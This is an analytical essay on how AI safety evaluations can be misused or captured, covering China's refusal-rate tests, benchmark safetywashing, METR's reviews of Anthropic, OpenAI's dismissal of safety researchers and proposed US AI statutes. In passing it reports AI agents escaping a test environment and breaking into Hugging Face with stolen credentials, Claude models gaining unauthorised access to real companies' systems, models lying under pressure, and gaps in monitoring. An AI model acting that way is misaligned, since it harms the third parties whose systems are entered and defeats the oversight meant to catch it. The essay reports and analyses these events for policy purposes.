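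Neutrality is hard to judge without a published test, and the only example of an ideological dogma that the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion. A cautious vendor might therefore adjust its model to suit the current administration, although the order's wording would also forbid bias in the administration's favor.

The order resembles the safety evaluations of 2023 and 2024 but probably owes little to them. Trump based it on his December 2020 order about trustworthy AI in federal agencies, and governments have always been able to set conditions on what they buy. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, is a clearer case of direct use of an earlier instrument. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023.

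China goes much further, because a company there must pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks, including discrimination and violations of privacy. The first category is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. To pass, a model has to meet three requirements:

- at least 90 percent of its sampled answers are acceptable;
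- it refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse;
- it refuses no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer, some of them about China's political system and history.

With the minimum sample of 300 questions for each refusal test, a model must refuse at least 285 forbidden questions and may refuse at most 15 permitted ones. A developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

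Chinese regulators issued the rules behind these assessments in July 2023, shortly before the White House commitments, and based them on a 2018 requirement for online services that can influence public opinion, so the assessments did not grow out of Western safety evaluations. The methods are similar, however, and a program that counts how often a model refuses questions about nerve gas can count refusals about the Tiananmen Square protests without modification. The closest American case of a safety evaluation acquiring political content is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, in which the office added political questions to its own security tests and counted Chinese Communist Party narratives in the answers.

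### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

An evaluation can also miss its purpose when nobody has a political aim. Some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) described as safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models. They then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

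Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general ability, including scores on well-known tests of truthfulness and knowledge about ethics. A company could therefore present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. Suppose a new model scores 80 on a truthfulness test and its predecessor scored 60. If models with the same general ability as the new one typically score 79, any special effort to make it truthful explains only one point of the gain.

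A gain can still be useful when the correlation is high. People who ask for medical advice, for example, are better off with a model that knows more medicine. Companies that spend heavily on capability may also spend heavily on safety, so some of the correlation may reflect real safety work. Ren and colleagues' finding matters most when a company cites such a score as evidence of its safety efforts, or a funder uses it to decide which safety research to support.

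*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a later paper by Ren and other colleagues, shows that testers can measure a model's honesty separately from its knowledge. Truthfulness tests usually mix the two. In the new test, testers first ask a neutral question to find out what the model treats as true, then pressure it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many models that had done well on truthfulness tests lied under pressure.

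The problem extends beyond safety. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that many did not clearly define what they were supposed to measure, and that only 16 percent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. A company that decides which results to publish can choose from many favorable ones.

### How outside evaluators depend on the companies

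METR, a nonprofit, tests frontier models and reviews the risk reports in which companies assess how likely their models are to cause a catastrophe. It needs access to unreleased models, internal records and employees, and the company under review controls that access.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It says that evaluators would see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions, and that they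 should not own shares in the company they assess.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such teams to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison for several reasons. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive.

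Gyges also traces a $10 million grant to METR back to Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The money reached METR through a RAND programme, and Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended this from the start. In its August 2026 *Updates*, METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. If that sum included the grant, the grant made up about a seventh of it, so METR could probably survive without the grant.

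METR also has an intellectual stake in the system. It published an outline of responsible scaling policies in September 2023, the same month Anthropic adopted one, and it now reviews reports that Anthropic writes under that policy.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, friendships and shared funding justify investigation but do not prove capture, which would require evidence that these ties changed a result. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. Unlike a bank, which cannot expel its government supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know this even if nobody mentions it.

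### What Anthropic's public reports left out

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of the company's August report. Misalignment is the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked under older terms, without the new access, and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

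Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A safety case that depends on limited ability gets weaker as models improve, which is the reverse of the problem with benchmarks whose scores rise with capability.

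The public version of Anthropic's report omitted examples that led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission may have been justified, because describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them, but it also removed evidence against the company's case.

In its next assessment, on 5 November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

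This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a safety concern for anyone who fears a race, but a company protecting its trade secrets would want the same redactions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

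*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which also differed in tone. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure but left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it.

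METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can now check whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold, but Anthropic still sets it and, according to the company's *Risk Report* (2026), recently updated it as part of changes to its policy.

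### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had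 done.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote in the letter that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

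The two accounts are compatible on one point, since an employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule by sending the wrong file. Whether that happened depends on the messages and the policy, which OpenAI has not published. Only Korbak has claimed that contact with METR played a part, and his claim concerns only his own case. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks, one of them from a safety team. The company cited confidentiality in both episodes, but this does not show that it uses confidentiality as a pretext.

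The dismissals may affect evaluations even if OpenAI's account is correct. Evaluators learn a lot from employees who volunteer information, such as which logs are incomplete or which safeguard often fails. After October, an OpenAI employee who is unsure what the rules allow has a strong reason to say less. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by explaining what kind of communication broke its rules, without revealing the information itself.

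### Whether dependent evaluators can still be useful

Defenders of these arrangements can point to a good record of unwelcome findings. In March 2026 METR (2026) disputed how well Anthropic's alignment assessment would detect a problem in Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In both cases METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report. METR also found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents in March. With a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, it found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring too, and published those results on 22 October, 13 days after OpenAI confirmed the dismissals.

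Preparing for an outside review can be useful in itself. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in it. The company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Without METR's review, the fourth incident might have stayed hidden for much longer.

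Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

This record is good evidence that METR does not simply approve what it receives. It is weaker evidence about the whole system, because the public sees only the reviews that companies allowed. The public would not know about a vetoed review unless METR could disclose the veto. The right to announce redactions, which METR had in November, partly solves this problem, but a company that wanted no scrutiny could still decline to take part.

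The criticisms so far have also cost the companies fairly little money. METR has faulted Anthropic's reasoning, monitoring and wording, but in its reviews of October 2025, October 2026 and November 2026 it agreed that the risk was low. None of those findings gave Anthropic a reason to withdraw a product. A conclusion that a finished model was too dangerous to release could cost a company billions of dollars, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet had to decide whether to let an outside evaluator publish such a conclusion.

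## Making instruments harder to misuse

On 10 June 2026, two days before the export-control order against Anthropic's models, Dario Amodei proposed letting the US government block the release of AI models if tests revealed unacceptable risks. His essay called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that Amodei wanted to limit the government's power to these four areas and add safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

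OpenAI had published a milder plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that plan could not block a release. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse one, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. David Sacks dismissed Amodei's idea as a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of compute. He said he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models.

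### Fewer powers or better statutes

Some critics think safety advocates should not ask for such powers at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. An official who can stop an unsafe model can also stop a safe one by calling it unsafe.
2. Sooner or later, some government will want to punish a company it dislikes.
3. Legal limits will fail to prevent this, or will work too slowly to help the company.
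4. Without the new power, that government would find it much harder to punish the company.

Judge Lin found in August that the Trump administration had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic, which is good evidence that governments will want to punish companies. The claim that they need a new power to do it, which means a low q in the earlier value model, is much weaker. Hegseth and Lutnick had no AI safety statute, yet Hegseth excluded Anthropic from military work and Lutnick's order took its newest models off the market.

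The argument for a better statute starts from the same events:

1. A government that considers a model dangerous will act whether or not it has a suitable law.
2. If it has none, it will use older laws that contain few protections for AI developers.
3. Congress could write those protections into a law made for the purpose.
4. Officials would then use the new law instead of the old ones.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology policy group, calls the export-control order the most restrictive action in the history of American AI policy. He adds that it came from an administration that had just ruled out mandatory licensing.

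It is doubtful that officials would give up the old laws once a careful AI statute existed. Trump, for example, turned to a narrower trade law for his tariffs only after the Supreme Court had ruled out the broader one. If the AI statute left every older power available, it might just give a hostile government one more option.

Future court decisions will help show which side is right. If judges quickly struck down every improvised control, a government without a special statute would have little power to abuse, and it would be unwise to give it more by passing one. But refusing to pass a statute protects nobody if judges let such controls stand. So far, the D.C. Circuit has upheld one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic, Judge Lin has ruled against the other, and no court has ruled on the export order.

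How officials behave once they have a narrow AI law would be even better evidence. It would favour better statutes if they kept to that law and left broader ones alone, and fewer powers if they used it against a critic and the courts did nothing. The United States has no such law yet, but the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a company withdraw a model, so the first examples may come from Europe. The present evidence somewhat favours a better statute, provided that it also stops officials from using older powers instead.

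Many safety organisations want the government to have more power. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen asked for binding standards set by the government and for compulsory independent audits.

### Limits on purpose

A purpose limit lists the only reasons for which officials may use a power. For example, the FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary restrict a model only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident involving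 help with weapons, autonomous crime or escape from human control.

A narrow definition would exclude disputes over contract terms, such as Hegseth's with Anthropic, but it would also exclude some serious harms. A model that contributed to 200 deaths, five in each of 40 separate incidents, would not meet the test.

The bill's drafters tried to stop officials from getting around the limit by using another law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the emergency power as the "exclusive means" by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Because the clause covers only those grounds, Lutnick could have argued that it did not apply to his letter, which cited a rule about foreign military-intelligence services. Congress could instead forbid other agencies to stop a model's release on any security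 ground, but that would also rule out ordinary export controls in cases where they make sense.

Even a broad clause may not bind later governments. In 1978 Congress made the procedures in its surveillance laws the "exclusive means" of wiretapping for intelligence inside the United States. After the September 2001 attacks, George W. Bush authorised wiretaps outside those procedures, and his lawyers argued that a later resolution on the use of military force allowed them.

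### Published criteria

Published criteria make favouritism easier to detect, because a rejected company can compare its case with the standard and with other companies' cases. They would have been most useful for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models under Trump's June order. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so a hospital network or power company could apply without White House contacts.

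Criteria for models are harder to publish in full because the tests need to stay secret, but officials can still publish the standard a model has to meet.

A vague standard gives officials nearly as much freedom as a secret one. Under the July FRONTIER text, large developers' precautions would be judged by whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An official could defend either answer for a model that might speed up drug research and also help someone make a pathogen.

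### Who makes the finding

If an independent body has to confirm that a model is dangerous, a minister can't restrict it just because a rival phoned. Rasser proposes a statutory agency built around CAISI. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, Congress would fund it directly, and it would have to publish unclassified findings. According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped version would need about $84 million a year.

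Critics reply that companies would capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the June order was itself a case of capture, because it began with a private report from a competitor to a cabinet secretary. That is partly fair, but the competitor, Amazon, was also an investor in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to want Anthropic's models withdrawn. Rasser goes too far in calling the risk from a statutory agency "strictly less" than the present one, because a captured agency could favour the same companies for decades, whereas Lutnick's order lasted 18 days.

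The Federation of American Scientists would use existing federally funded research centres, run by organisations such as MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money and would be well protected against pressure from Anthropic. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, although a further assessment would take extra time. But the Defense Department would choose which centres took part, and it sponsors several of them, so they would be poorly protected against pressure from Hegseth.

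A president can undermine either design through appointments and budgets. Fixed terms offer less protection than they once did. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. The July FRONTIER text would not create this kind of independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the new under secretary for AI security and make the finding needed for an emergency order.

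A regular schedule for reviews would also help, because officials could not time a review to suit a political dispute. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), suggests assessing each company's most capable models perhaps every quarter. These assessments would also cover unreleased models, which employees can misuse and thieves can steal.

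### Graduated remedies and fast court review

Officials with a choice of remedies have less excuse for a drastic one. Rasser proposes four levels:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer fixes the flaw and monitors use.
- If the model gives moderate help to people who misuse it, the developer restricts access and keeps fuller logs.
- If users can bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, officials impose temporary restrictions until the developer fixes the problem.
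- For an acute threat to national security, officials issue an emergency order and begin a classified review.

In June, Anthropic would have put the flaw in Fable 5 at the lowest level, while Sacks's account suggests one of the two highest. The levels would not have settled the dispute, but an official would have had to explain in writing why a patch was not enough.

Rasser would allow 72 hours for an emergency review and 30 days for a full written determination. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Seventy-two hours is very little time to test a frontier model, but the reviewers would only have to check one specific claim against results they already had. Rasser notes that CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations.

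Under the July FRONTIER text, a provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90. The company could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. These rights would be valuable against a long ban but much less useful against a short one, which could end before a court ruled. Lutnick's order and OpenAI's limited preview each ended within three weeks, while Lin's preliminary injunction, which was quick by the standards of American courts, came 23 days after Hegseth's designation.

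A hostile official could issue a provisional order just before a company's launch, let it run for six weeks and withdraw it before a judge ruled. Requiring a judge to confirm each order within a week would make this harder. But officials would also have to assemble evidence quickly, some of it classified, and judges might defer to them anyway, as the D.C. Circuit did in the case over Claude.

### Equal treatment of similar models

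A rule of equal treatment would require officials who restrict one model to restrict others with the same dangerous ability, or to explain the difference in writing. Under this rule, Lutnick would have had to restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5 too, which Anthropic said could find the same software flaws, or explain why Fable was more dangerous.

American law already offers some protection against unequal treatment. Since 2000 the Supreme Court has allowed a single claimant to challenge such treatment if it has no rational basis, although almost any plausible security concern would provide one. Under a stricter rule, officials who found a flaw in one model would have to test its competitors before acting, and they might end up restricting five models when one patch would have been enough. They also could not apply the same restrictions effectively to a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

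Officials can technically satisfy the rule by choosing a test that only the disfavoured company's model fails. They can also restrict every similar model and then give their friends quick exemptions, so the rule must cover exemptions too.

### Expiry dates and updated definitions

An expiry date forces officials to justify a restriction again or let it end. This achieves little if renewal is easy, as the yearly renewals under the emergency powers act of 1977 show. FRONTIER requires a new finding every 90 days, which is better, although a secretary could write much the same finding each time. Congress could require an outside body to agree to every renewal after the first, but a dangerous model might then return because reviewers missed a deadline.

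Technical definitions need a similar routine because they go out of date. The July FRONTIER text requires a review of its thresholds at least every two years, with published reasons. Officials must consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, but they may only raise the thresholds. This prevents them from lowering the thresholds to bring small developers under the law. But raising a threshold of 10^26 operations would be the wrong change if some of the best models now take fewer operations than that, as Jared Kaplan reported in December.

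Such a model would fall outside the bill's outdated definition of a frontier model, so the secretary could not use an emergency order against it and officials would have only the older laws. The developer would also lack the new safeguards, including the exclusive-means clause, which covers only frontier models. A power to lower the threshold, limited to models that do well on published capability tests, would address both problems.

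### The three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by then.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
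| Who assesses models | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Model meets government safety standards |
| Effect on stronger state laws | They remain | They remain | They remain |
| Status | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

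The MONITOR Act is the most open to misuse by delay. Under a licensing law, a company cannot release its model until an official agrees, so a hostile official can block the release by not answering. To block a release with an emergency power, an official has to act and give reasons. Congress could reduce this difference by making applications count as approved unless an official refuses them, with reasons, within 30 days.

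The SAFE AI Act has the strictest safety requirements of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability, and so in effect ban fully automated AI research. If officials could set different limits for different companies, they could hold back a company they disliked without blocking a release. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability is harder to use for political ends because private claimants bring the cases and courts decide them.

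The bill's timing is also a concern, because officials might be able to halt models well before its safety standards took effect. Hashim and colleagues report that the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. The sponsors promise due process and a "targeted" power for serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They are still asking for comments, so they could delay the emergency power until the standards exist, or make it temporary.

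All three bills would leave stronger state laws in force, which is a recent change. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, argued that a federal law could help only if it replaced state laws. Companies would find one set of rules cheaper. But if a federal regulator stopped enforcing its rules, or enforced them only against its enemies, state laws would be the public's main remaining protection.

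Sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version of FRONTIER, has not formally joined the revised version. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, although no federal statute requires them to.

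### Constitutional limits on licensing

American courts distrust laws that require permission before someone can speak. They have not decided how far a model's weights or answers count as speech, but two Supreme Court cases indicate what a licensing law would need if those are protected. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court ruled that a film censor must carry the burden of proof, decide quickly and allow a prompt court ruling. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), it struck down an ordinance that gave a mayor almost unlimited discretion over newspaper vending racks. Published criteria and fast review may therefore be constitutional requirements for a licensing law as well as good policy.

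In the closest precedent on software, a federal appeals panel in California ruled in 1999 that requiring licences to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before judges could settle the question.

Companies also have a right to due process whether or not a model is speech. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit considered a presidential order that made Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, give up wind farm projects near a navy site. The judges ruled that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. A statute that allowed secret findings with no chance to reply would probably fail the same test, at least where the evidence was unclassified.

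Courts may also require Congress to authorise AI controls clearly, because under the major questions doctrine, executive powers of great economic or political importance need clear statutory authority. Legion LegalTech relied on the doctrine in its abandoned lawsuit over the June order. Rasser concludes that Congress should pass a clear statute, but an opponent of new powers could conclude that Congress should do nothing and let courts strike down any controls officials impose without one.

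### Private verifiers and competing enforcers

Congress could license several private testers instead of relying on one government tester, so that no single official could control every assessment. The July FRONTIER text would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports this approach because specialists could update their methods as AI changes, while the Commerce Department would intervene only against imminent catastrophic risks.

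Developers would choose and pay their verifiers from a government-approved list, which creates a weakness familiar from credit ratings. Suppose there are three verifiers, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of accepting an inadequate safety plan. A developer assigned one at random has a 20 percent chance of getting such a plan accepted. If the developer can find out in advance what all three would decide, the chance that at least one would accept it rises to about 49 percent. Competition makes this worse if verifiers win customers by being lenient, so the regulator should assign verifiers to developers.

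FRONTIER includes some protections that never applied to the rating agencies. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. It would have to send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress them. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

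Other provisions would weaken outside scrutiny. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* notes that verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits, except for claims over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Their reports to the government would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Because the under secretary could revoke their licences, a hostile administration could pressure verifiers much as it might pressure its own staff.

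State attorneys general could provide a further check by enforcing the same law. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), written about an earlier draft, says that with several enforcers "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". The July text weakens this check. Once the US attorney general sues a developer under its reporting rules, states cannot sue over the same violations and must pause any cases they have already begun. An administration friendly to a company could therefore protect it by suing and then letting the case drag on.
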